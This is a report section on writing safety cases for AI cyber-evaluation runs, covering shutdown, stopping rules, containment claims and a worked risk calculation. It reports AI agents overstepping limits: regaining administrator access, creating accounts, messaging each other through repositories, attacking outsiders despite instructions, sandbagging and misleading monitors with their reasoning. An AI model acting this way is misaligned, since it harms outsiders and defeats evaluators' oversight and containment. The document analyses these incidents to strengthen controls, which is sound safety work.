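Ending an agent's process stops that agent from choosing further actions, but programs it launched, tasks it scheduled and work it handed to other agents may continue. Saved instructions and changed settings can also affect later runs. Stopping the agent can even trigger more activity if another program reacts when the agent stops.

Lu proposes coordinated shutdown. During the run, the environment records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved, in a log the agents can't alter. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses the log to find and cancel related work, disable schedules and revoke access. Before it stops an agent, the controller has to disable anything that would react to that agent's absence.

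OpenAI's experience shows how much can remain after a run is stopped. On 19 July, agents in a later run regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left. Within hours of stopping the first runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the internal research models, but they then found another version still running, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI didn't link that version to the attack, but a company that needs ten days to find every running copy of a model can't promise to stop it quickly.

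Coordinated shutdown works only on things the evaluator controls. It can't retrieve data that an agent has sent elsewhere or remove a malicious package from a stranger's computer. AISI needed GitHub's help to clear up what its agents had left there.

### Stopping rules and the authority to halt

A stopping rule is a condition, set before a run, for halting it. Lu gives three: a threat to the outer boundary, reaching a test limit, and losing adequate monitoring. The last is easy to overlook because nothing visibly bad has happened, but evaluators who can't see what the agent is doing no longer know whether the run is safe.

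A good stopping rule uses a signal that people can recognise without debate. For example, staff can apply "Stop if the agent contacts any address outside the allowlist" at any hour, and software can enforce it. A rule such as "Stop if the agent's behaviour is concerning" requires a discussion, which delays the decision while the agent carries on. Some behaviour is too unusual for a precise rule, so staff also need the power to stop a run on suspicion. Pausing a run is often better than ending it because it preserves the agent's state while people investigate.

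Anyone on duty who sees the signal should be able to halt the run without agreement from the team that wants the result. That team has a reason to let the run continue, because stopping it loses them time, computing power and perhaps a release deadline, while any harm from continuing would fall on strangers. Its members also know the test well enough to find innocent explanations for strange behaviour. They can still supply context, but waiting for their agreement would delay the halt. At AISI, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and the institute then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

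The on-call staff may have misjudged the danger in June. OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't suggest that researchers pressed for the run to continue. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its 30-minute rule is sensible because it makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain. But the rule includes the research team among those assessing the alert and doesn't settle what happens if the teams disagree.

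Restarting a run should require stronger justification than stopping one, since an unnecessary halt usually wastes only money and time. After OpenAI's hasty restart on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within a day. Since the attack, the company has required a separate decision to restart each workload, even for lower-risk cyber evaluations. Johnson reports that the US agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarts, but evaluators should be able to stop a run without involving an executive first.

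### The US guidance and the people affected

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; contain and shut down the activity |
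| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

Much of the preparation is meant to shorten later delays. The agencies advise evaluators to write down how they will respond to particular scenarios, automate enforcement and build ways to cut off an agent quickly. Staff should agree on how to score the severity of an incident, then practise with drills. They should also score near-misses, which are events that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The takeover of OpenAI's package service in June would have counted as a full control incident, even though no outsider had yet been harmed. If staff had agreed on a severity scale beforehand, those on call would have had less reason to treat the takeover as part of a normal test.

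Harm can continue after a run ends, for example if stolen credentials still work, and victims can't protect themselves from an attack they don't know about. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure didn't know they had been attacked until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Evaluators should therefore warn affected outsiders as soon as they have credible evidence, without waiting for a full investigation.

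The agencies also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to the evaluator. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, but the two companies took four more days to connect it to OpenAI's agents. The channel helps only if the victim can tell whose agent attacked it, so evaluators also need to check public reports of attacks against their own records.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Because the practices are voluntary, outsiders can't rely on them for a warning. Responsibilities are also unsettled. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work, along with evidence collection and information sharing. An evaluator that wants to count notification as a safeguard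 has to name the person who will contact victims, and set a deadline for that contact, before the run begins.

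## What a safety case for an evaluation run must establish

A safety case must show that an evaluator's safety practices work together to keep the risk of a particular set of runs low enough. The US guidance on incidents, which Johnson calls the federal government's most detailed on securing test sandboxes, lists practices to adopt. But an evaluator can have a sandbox, a compute cap, stopping rules and a plan for warning victims, and still have no good reason to think the next run is safe. For example, the team may have tested the sandbox with a weaker model, or chosen the cap on the assumption that agents can't share results.

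### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a template for a cyber safety case, using a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute that is now AISI published it.

A claim is a statement about the world, such as "agents in this sandbox cannot reach the internet". The claims at the top of a case are broad, and those at the bottom are narrow enough to check. The evidence supporting the narrow claims may be a test result, a log, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion.

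An argument is the reason the lower claims support the one above. The template mostly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that the sandbox is closed because each of its three network connections is closed. That works only if there is no fourth connection, which needs its own support. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. An evaluator might argue that an agent won't escape the sandbox because a team of human hackers couldn't, which assumes that the hackers were at least as good at escaping as the agent.

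A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false despite the evidence. For example, if the evidence that a sandbox is closed is a blocked test connection, a second, untested network is a defeater. Writing down possible defeaters gives reviewers something specific to check.

### From test results to a safe release

The template's cyber argument starts from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

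The developer then picks capture-the-flag challenges that stand in for this attack and sets a pass mark, ideally by measuring how well people at each skill level do. If the model scores below the pass mark, and the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, the developer concludes that it can't turn a novice into an apprentice. A model that fails at the easiest dangerous uses is unlikely to manage harder ones. For new kinds of attack that nobody can test in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline.

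The safety case template from Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, which infers from a model's low evaluation score that the model is safe to release. An evaluator deciding whether to start a run has no score yet, so the evidence the argument rests on is missing. The template also treats the evaluation itself as harmless. The attackers it considers are people using the model, and Goemans and colleagues called threats from AI systems acting autonomously speculative at that stage.

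Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, did recognise that serious harm could happen during evaluation. They argue that a case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has to cover training and testing as well as release. They also split the risk into three factors. Adapted to an agent that might act against outsiders, the split is:

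P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(harm, if it tries)

An inability argument relies on the first factor being small, but the evaluator doesn't know that factor before the run. Alignment training is meant to reduce the second, but Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too immature to support a safety case, and the agents of 2026 gave no reason to disagree. The third factor is therefore the most useful to an evaluator, who has to show that the controls would prevent harm even if the agent tried to get around them. AISI (2026) reached the same conclusion from its own incident.

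### The top claim

A safety case for a run needs a top-level claim that the risk to outsiders is below a stated level, given the specific model, configuration, task set, compute budget and environment.

Each term has to be exact. The model is one saved version, and the configuration specifies its scaffold, its tools and which safeguards the evaluators have removed. The budget covers the tokens per run, the number of runs and the number of agents working at once. Outsiders are people and organisations that have not agreed to bear the risk. The level might be a 1-in-10,000 chance, across the whole set of runs, that an agent enters an outsider's system or contacts a stranger.

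Loosely defined terms made a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 harder to assess. The case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, deployed internally, could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises it for being unusually explicit about its argument. But the reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" and had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" extended to Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

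Goemans and colleagues described the acceptable level of risk in words, not numbers, because they thought nobody could yet measure it reliably. For an evaluation run, a rough number is still better than the word "acceptable", because an evaluator can decide what that word means after seeing how risky the run looks.

Eight sub-claims support the top claim:

1. The evaluators have identified the possible harms and the people they could affect.
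2. The agent's capability at the planned budget is below a stated bound, with a margin for error.
3. Someone independent has tested the containment boundary against an agent at least that capable.
4. The tasks are solvable, and the instructions state the scope.
5. Runs cannot combine their effects.
6. Detection and shutdown are faster than harm.
7. The evaluators can warn and help anyone affected.
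8. The information justifies the remaining risk.

### Harms and affected parties

The template's combination of attacker, method and target also applies to an evaluation run. The agent is the attacker, the method is a tool or connection it has, and the target is an outsider. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends listing every tool, credential and network path before the run. The evaluators can then ask what an agent could do with each item and to whom. For example, an agent could use a package registry to reach everyone who downloads from it, and an invented company name could lead the agent to a real company with the same name.

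The list also has to include combinations of causes. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether it covered mistakes, or misalignment combined with human misuse. In 2026, agents repeatedly harmed outsiders by exploiting configuration errors that people had made. A case that treats misalignment and human error separately could miss such incidents.

This claim fails if the list omits even one plausible route to harm, at least until the evaluators have dealt with that route. The people who wrote the list are poorly placed to notice what it omits, so *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to work out the routes themselves and compare their results with the list.

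### Capability at the planned budget

The bound should apply to skills that matter for containment, such as finding unknown flaws in virtual machine software, because a score on a question set is weak evidence of those skills. Evidence comes from runs that the evaluators have already carried out safely.

Testing cannot make the bound certain. In their companion paper on the limits of evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the instances of a common memory flaw in one benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A margin that covers only random variation between runs would be far too small for such a gain.

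The claim fails if the agent does better than predicted on a closed range, even if it stays in scope. If the evaluators can't justify any margin, they should assume the agent can do everything the tasks test for and rely on the other claims.

### The containment boundary

The evidence that the boundary holds is a failed attack on it by someone who didn't build it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before the controls are used. The AI attackers should work only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

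An evaluator may have no attacker as capable as the agent except the agent itself. One solution is to have the agent attempt the escape test, under Anthropic's rules. Another is to give a well-understood model or a human team advantages that the agent won't have, such as the sandbox's source code, a working password or a starting position outside the innermost layer. If they still fail to escape, that is some evidence that a stronger agent without those advantages would fail too. The strength of that evidence is a matter of judgement, because a more capable agent may think of an attack that a weaker one would miss even with help.

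The US agencies also want organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The attackers must therefore test the environment as it actually runs. A breakout or an unexpected open connection immediately disproves the claim. The claim also fails, less visibly, if the tested environment differs from the one the agents will use.

### Solvable tasks and a stated scope

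An agent with clear limits and a legitimate route to the flag has less reason to look elsewhere. The evidence for this claim is the prompt and a known solution that works within its restrictions.

The claim fails if a known solution doesn't work, or if an agent in a pilot run treats an outsider as part of the exercise. Even perfect evidence supports only a modest conclusion, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after being told not to. Clear tasks don't strengthen the boundary, though they can make agents test it less often.

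### Effects that combine across runs

The top claim covers the whole set of runs, so evidence about a single run is enough only if the runs are isolated from one another. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that evaluators use infrastructure once and then discard it, and that they restrict agents to the intended communication channels. They also advise mapping where an agent could leave something that persists.

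The evidence that agents are isolated from one another is that they have read-only access to every shared service and that a marker planted in one run does not appear in any other. Finding the marker in another run, or a message from one agent to another, disproves the claim. If the evaluation is meant to study teamwork, the safety case must assess the group instead of the single agent throughout, and the capability bound applies to what the group can do with its total budget.

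### Detection and shutdown

Evaluators can measure how quickly they respond by running unannounced drills. Somebody plants an out-of-scope action, perhaps outside working hours, and records how long staff take to stop everything involved. The claim that staff can respond in time holds only if even the slowest drill was faster than the fastest plausible harm.

Such harm can come quickly. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the incident to show that ordinary oversight can fail even when the system it oversees is not deceptive. OpenAI's new response targets would have been too slow to prevent Knight's losses.

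### Warning and helping outsiders

The safety case should name who will contact any victims and set a deadline for doing so. It should also show that the evaluator can trace any outgoing connection to a particular run and has rehearsed handing over logs that a victim can use.

Victims may need help as well as a warning. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands and malicious code because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. An evaluator could arrange in advance for victims to get expert help, or access to a model that will do the analysis.

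The claim fails if the run could affect more people than the evaluator could contact. A small evaluation team could not have phoned all the targets that Anthropic's research model scanned.

### Whether the information justifies the risk

The 2024 template omits benefits on the assumption that someone else has already weighed them in setting the acceptable level of risk. A safety case for an evaluation run has to include that weighing.

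Before the run, the evaluators should write down which decision the result will inform, who will make it and which scores would change it. They should also explain why a safer test wouldn't answer the question.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, the main ones are that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation brought out the model's full abilities. These assumptions matter much more for a low score than for a high one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can break into that network, but a failed attempt means little unless the assumptions hold. If evaluators expect the model to fail and can't justify the assumptions, they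 would be taking a risk for a result they couldn't interpret.

The claim fails if the scorer can't distinguish cheating from success, or if the developer has already decided to release the model regardless of the result.

### How much confidence the claims give

The level of risk in the top claim is separate from the evaluator's confidence in that claim. An evaluator might put the chance of harm below 1 in 1,000 but be only 80% confident in the reasoning behind it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this distinction to a seven-part fragment of the cyber template. They needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Eight claims that all had to be true would need about 99.4% each for the same overall confidence, which is more than anyone can justify for a new model.

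A failure in one of the eight doesn't necessarily lead to harm. If either the boundary or a fast shutdown would be enough to prevent a harm, both have to fail before it happens. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. That helps only if the arguments don't share a weakness, such as underestimating the agent.

### Using earlier evidence

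An evaluator who doesn't know what a new model can do usually knows something about its close relatives. Let C be the highest capability that earlier tests have shown, m the margin for what might have changed since, and B the capability that the boundary has withstood. The case needs:

C + m ≤ B

Capability isn't a single number, so this is only a way of setting out the argument. But it breaks the circularity, because C comes from finished runs and B comes from attacks on the boundary. Each run can rely on results from earlier, safer runs. The first run can be a written test, where the model has no tools and the evaluator doesn't need to assume the model is weak.

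Earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the same model saved during training, are often the most similar models. The margin should be at least as large as the largest improvement between past checkpoints that were about as far apart.

Smaller budgets help because capability has tended to rise smoothly with compute. AISI's estimates imply that each doubling of the token budget multiplies the length of cyber task the best models could complete by about 1.6. If the trend continued, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would raise that length from 14 hours to about 22, and the evaluators could plan their attacks on the boundary for that level of capability.

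Evidence from related models is the weakest. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends comparing an internal model's scores with those of public models, because the marginal risk depends on what the internal model adds. If a new model scores no higher than one the public has used for months, a surprise is less likely. But models of similar scale can differ in their training, as OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

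All of this fails if capability jumps by more than m. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways developers can miss a jump. The tests may be too far apart, or a dangerous skill may appear without the easier skill that was supposed to come first. In *Declare and Justify*, they add that nobody can predict whether there will be a gap between the two skills or how large it will be.

Evaluators can still watch for signs of a jump, such as the newer Mythos Preview's first success on the Cooling Tower range. They should also suspect a jump when a model has a new training method or a much better scaffold, even before they see a score. An unexpectedly low score is also a warning, because the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model on examples of success to bring out hidden abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't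 supply examples of skills they don't have.

After a jump, the evaluators should discard the forecast instead of adding a little to the margin. They can then go back to measuring C in a closed range with small budgets.

### Changes that void the case

A safety case describes one arrangement at one time. The reviewers of DeepMind's case asked how long it was meant to stay valid, since DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. They wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An evaluator can include a list of such behaviours in the case.

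| Change | Claims it undermines | What the evaluators have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint, further training or fewer safeguards | Capability, boundary | Measure capability again on a closed range |
| Better scaffold, new tool or larger budget | Harms, capability, detection | Extend the list of harms; raise the budget in stages |
| More agents, or a new channel between them | Combined effects | Repeat the marker test; set a bound for the group |
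| New task or different prompt | Solvable tasks and scope | Run the known solution again |
| Software update, new permitted service or new contractor | Harms, boundary | Attack and verify the boundary again |
| Monitor failure or no trained staff on duty | Detection and shutdown | Halt until both are back |
| Incident or near-miss | Any claim it contradicts | Halt, investigate and revise the case |
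| Expiry date | All | Review the whole case |

Events outside the evaluator's organization can also void a safety case. A newly published flaw in the virtual machine software undermines the boundary claim even if the evaluator has changed nothing. When Anthropic disclosed the open connections in Irregular's environments, every other Irregular customer had reason to halt its runs and check its own environments.

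With a structured case, a change doesn't always require a complete rewrite. Lu proposes research into when teams can reuse earlier findings about their controls and what they must retest. Rewording a prompt shouldn't require teams to repeat their test attacks on the virtual machines, but several small changes can add up to an environment that nobody has tested as a whole.

UK AISI responded to its July incident much as if it were withdrawing a safety case and writing a new one. It says it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had strengthened its controls and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped. OpenAI, by contrast, let its evaluation continue after the takeover in June. That takeover would have contradicted the boundary claim in a written safety case.

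### Paperwork and rationalisation

A team that wants to run a test can usually write a document saying that the test is safe, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's own case. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to make any decisions or had written it as a research exercise. The case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They gave real counterexamples, including a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024.

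This supports the objection, since a careful team had left an important premise almost undefended. But the team had written the premise down, so outsiders could find it and attack it. Nobody could do that with the reasoning behind the evaluation runs of July 2026, because most of it existed only as habits and set-up notes.

Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the developer, to find flaws in the safety case. Evaluators can also write down the risk level and the defeaters before they collect the evidence, which makes it harder to adjust the argument to fit the evidence. Rejected drafts are worth keeping too. If an evaluator's safety cases have never stopped or changed a run, the evaluator is probably writing them only as a formality.

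### Failures nobody thought of

Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core challenge for AI safety cases may be uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think this uncertainty is worse for autonomous systems than for human misuse, because an AI system may notice routes to harm that people miss. For example, probably no one at OpenAI would have listed the hazard that agents could use the package service to post messages to each other.

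Some controls, such as a network with no outside connection, block even the routes that nobody thought to list. Such controls make completeness easier to argue for an evaluation run than for a release, because the evaluator builds the environment and can count its connections, whereas millions of people use a released model in settings the developer never sees.

A safety case can't rule out an unknown flaw in the control itself. The evaluators can reduce the harm such a flaw would cause by keeping useful credentials away from the sandbox, running fewer agents at once and using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. They should also include an allowance for unknown failures in the stated risk, because leaving it out amounts to claiming that the chance of such failures is zero.

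### Delay and depth of argument

Safety cases take time. Six people spent one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, or about four months of full-time work for one person. A slow safety case can do harm if the developer releases the model before the test happens.

Barnett and Thiergart write in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations should probably go ahead even if developers can't justify the assumptions behind them, because the results are still useful. This is a good reason to run an inconclusive test, but it doesn't justify endangering strangers, because the assumptions they discuss concern what can be concluded about a model from its score.

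The depth of a safety case should match the risk of the run. Car makers already work this way, using a standard that grades a hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. For an evaluation, the equivalent questions are how bad the worst plausible outcome is, how many outsiders the agents could reach, and how quickly staff could stop them. An evaluation made up of written questions may need only a half-page safety case. One that gives an unreleased model live internet access with its safeguards off needs all eight claims, with evidence for each. Barrett and colleagues add that for lower-risk systems, engineers can use an estimate of confidence to judge when they have done enough.

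Most runs reuse an earlier environment, so evaluators can write the safety case for a closed range once, keep it up to date, and add a page for each new model or task set.

If time is still short, the evaluators can reduce the scope of the run instead of skipping parts of the safety argument, because they have less to justify in a smaller run. With two days left before a release, for example, they could run ten agents on a closed range that already has a valid safety case and leave out the live-internet test.

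## A worked safety case with numbers

This invented example shows how the sub-claims combine into a decision. An evaluator plans 300 runs of a cyber evaluation on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens. The sandbox connects only to the model and to a software mirror, which is a local copy of public software packages.

### The chain of events

In this example, an incident means an agent gets into an outsider's system or contacts a stranger. An incident requires three steps to happen in the same run, and the probability of each depends on the step before it.

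| Step | Symbol | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent attempts an out-of-scope action | q | 0.082 | Observed in 10 of 122 runs at AISI |
| The boundary fails | b | 0.01 | Assumed |
| Monitoring does not stop the agent in time | m | 0.1 | Assumed |

If failures are independent in each run, the chance of an incident in one run is:

q × b × m = 0.082 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000082

Over 300 runs, the expected number of incidents is 0.025. The formula for repeated runs gives a 2.4% chance of at least one.

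Even the observed value comes from a different exercise, which had open internet access and different models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives a second estimate, from an automated monitor that looked for actions outside a task's scope or rules. The Decoder reports that the five models tested attempted such actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A rate of 14.1% would raise the expected number of incidents to 0.042. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, but they also include offences that harm no outsider, such as looking up a solution online. In the simulated scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, the rate of the most serious step ranged from 0% to 60% across eight models, and nobody can say in advance where an unreleased model would fall in that range. At 60%, the expected number of incidents would be 0.18.

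There is even less evidence for b and m. In the environments where a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open, b was effectively 1. The value of m was also close to 1 in many evaluations, because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier might justify an m of 0.1, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

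### When one fault affects every run

The calculation so far treats the boundary as if it had a fresh 1-in-100 chance of failing each time an agent tested it. In practice, evaluators usually copy one configuration to every run. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-100 chance of a misconfiguration that leaves the boundary open in all 300 runs, and that otherwise it holds in all of them. The chance of at least one incident is then:

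b × [1 − (1 − qm)^300] = 0.01 × 0.915 ≈ 0.9%

The expected number of incidents is still 0.025, because they now come in clusters. If the boundary fails, the evaluator should expect two or three. So the lower chance of an incident doesn't make the plan safer for outsiders on average.

Now suppose that the same fault also disables monitoring, perhaps because the monitor reads its network records from the misconfigured gateway. Whenever the boundary fails, m is then 1 instead of 0.1, and about 25 runs lead to incidents. The expected number of incidents rises tenfold, to 0.25, but the chance of any incident rises only from 0.9% to 1.0%. An evaluator who looked only at the chance of an incident would hardly notice that the monitor had become useless.

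*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives such a shared fault, or common cause, its own term in the calculation. Let c be the chance of a fault that defeats both controls, and let b and m now cover only their separate failures:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × b × m

With b and m as before and no common cause, both controls fail together 1 time in 1,000. Adding a common cause that disables both 1 time in 500 triples that rate. Making the monitor ten times better would then reduce the rate by less than a third, because most joint failures would still come from the common cause. Controls that use different technologies, signal paths and power sources are less likely to share such a fault.

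Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

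The same problem can affect an AI monitor that resembles the agent it watches. Across many pairs of models, errors are more correlated when the models are more capable. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the PyPI incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. The monitor may therefore be most likely to fail in the runs where an agent leaves scope.

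### Changing the plan

The evaluator could change the plan in four ways, and most of the effects are assumptions:

- **Fewer runs.** The evaluator carries out 30 runs instead of 300.
- **Staged budget.** The first 30 runs get 10 million tokens each, which lowers q to 0.0085 if the risk is constant per token. Staff then review the runs and the boundary, and have a 50% chance (assumed) of finding a shared fault before the other 270 runs.
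- **Solvable tasks.** Checking the tasks halves q to 0.041 (assumed).
- **Verified boundary.** Testing finds and fixes nine faults in ten, which lowers b to 0.001 (assumed).

Each cell gives the expected number of incidents, followed by the chance of at least one.

| Plan | Independent failures | Shared boundary fault | Fault also disables monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.025 (2.4%) | 0.025 (0.92%) | 0.25 (1.0%) |
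| Fewer runs | 0.0025 (0.25%) | 0.0025 (0.22%) | 0.025 (0.92%) |
| Staged budget | 0.022 (2.2%) | 0.011 (0.46%) | 0.11 (0.61%) |
| Solvable tasks | 0.012 (1.2%) | 0.012 (0.71%) | 0.12 (1.0%) |
| Verified boundary | 0.0025 (0.25%) | 0.0025 (0.09%) | 0.025 (0.10%) |

Verifying the boundary helps most. Cutting the number of runs lowers the expected number of incidents just as much, but it loses nine-tenths of the data, and if one fault both opens the boundary and disables monitoring, even 30 runs are almost certain to include an incident. The staged budget is useful mainly when there is a shared fault for the review to find.

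This ranking depends on how many faults verification catches. If it caught only half of them, cutting the runs would lower the expected number more than verification would.

The expected number is proportional to each of the three probabilities, so the most uncertain one, b, affects it most. The plausible ranges used here are also judgements. If q could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.6, the expected number varies 60-fold. For m, a range of 0.01 to 1 gives a 100-fold variation. For b, which could be 1 in 10,000 for a well-tested boundary or 1 in 10 for a neglected one, the variation is 1,000-fold.

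A single best guess for b can make the plan look safer than it is. Suppose the evaluator thinks 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are equally likely. The middle value is 0.01, but the average is 0.037, which raises the expected number of incidents to 0.09. The worst case contributes most of the average, so omitting it would hide most of the risk.

The three probabilities may also rise together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that a model's capabilities tend to be correlated, so one that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If an agent is stronger than expected and q, b and m all double, the expected number rises eightfold.

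### Severity

Counting incidents gives a brief scan of a stranger's server the same weight as an attack on thousands of companies. The evaluator can add a rough severity scale, but must assume the share of incidents at each level and the cost of each incident.

| Severity | Example | Share of incidents | Cost of each | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An agent contacts a stranger or briefly enters a server | 80% | $10,000 | $8,000 |
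| Serious | An agent steals an organisation's data or credentials | 19% | $1 million | $190,000 |
| Severe | Malicious code spreads through widely used software | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The average incident costs about $10.2 million, and severe incidents account for 98% of that. If they made up 0.1% of incidents instead of 1%, the average would fall to about $1.2 million. The $1 billion figure for a severe incident matches one of the thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues cite. The other threshold is more than 50 deaths.

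Nobody has the data to choose between those shares. About ten known incidents in 2026 reached outsiders' systems or people, and none is known to have caused losses near $1 billion. Zero in ten is compatible with a true share of up to about 26%.

Clusters of incidents also matter because they make a severe incident more likely. With a shared boundary fault and working monitoring, the original plan has about a 0.02% chance of at least one severe incident. If the fault also disables monitoring, that chance rises to 0.22%, because 25 incidents give the agents many more opportunities to do something catastrophic.

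### Whether the numbers are worth having

Rules for frontier AI do not settle whether evaluators should use numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates of risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that breaks a risk into a chain of events, asks experts for a range of values at each step, and repeatedly samples from those ranges to estimate the total. The paper argues that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly", and therefore easier to improve. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

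Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, give several reasons to doubt the results of risk models. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". Small changes to poorly supported inputs can greatly change the result, and extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. A model that covers only some routes to harm may give a lower bound on the risk. The catastrophes being modelled have not happened, so researchers cannot check the predictions against outcomes.

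Murray and colleagues accept some of these limits. They advise modelling extreme outcomes separately, because their own method probably underestimates them. They also expect that if evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the error will lower the risk estimates in every scenario at once and outweigh any other uncertainty. One risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

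Evaluation runs are easier to study than the catastrophes in that debate, because evaluators can test their own controls experimentally. If they plant 30 out-of-scope actions and the monitor misses three, the estimate for m is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. The interval is wide, but the estimate is much better than a guess. An evaluator who has never run such a test has little justification for claiming that m is 0.1.

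Rough numbers can also help an evaluator choose between precautions, even when the total is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two risk models may give different estimates of the damage but still show that the same precaution helps most. In the example, verifying the boundary ranks first or ties for first in every column, although the expected number of incidents differs tenfold between columns. Deciding whether a run is safe enough requires more caution, and Jackson and colleagues suggest using conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates for thresholds. The evaluator should therefore compare the worst of the three cases with the limit, and should not sign off based on the 0.025 alone.

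### The decision

Suppose that, before doing the calculation, the evaluator limited the chance of any incident across the whole set of runs to 0.2% and the chance of a severe one to 0.02%. The original plan exceeds both limits in all three cases, so the evaluator rejects it.

The evaluator then verifies the boundary and checks the tasks, but keeps all 300 runs. With b at 0.001 and q at 0.041, the highest chance of any incident across the three cases is 0.12%. An assumed allowance of 0.05% for unlisted failures raises this to 0.17%. The highest chance of a severe incident is about 0.012%. The revised plan is within both limits, but it would exceed the limit for any incident if b were above about 0.00125.

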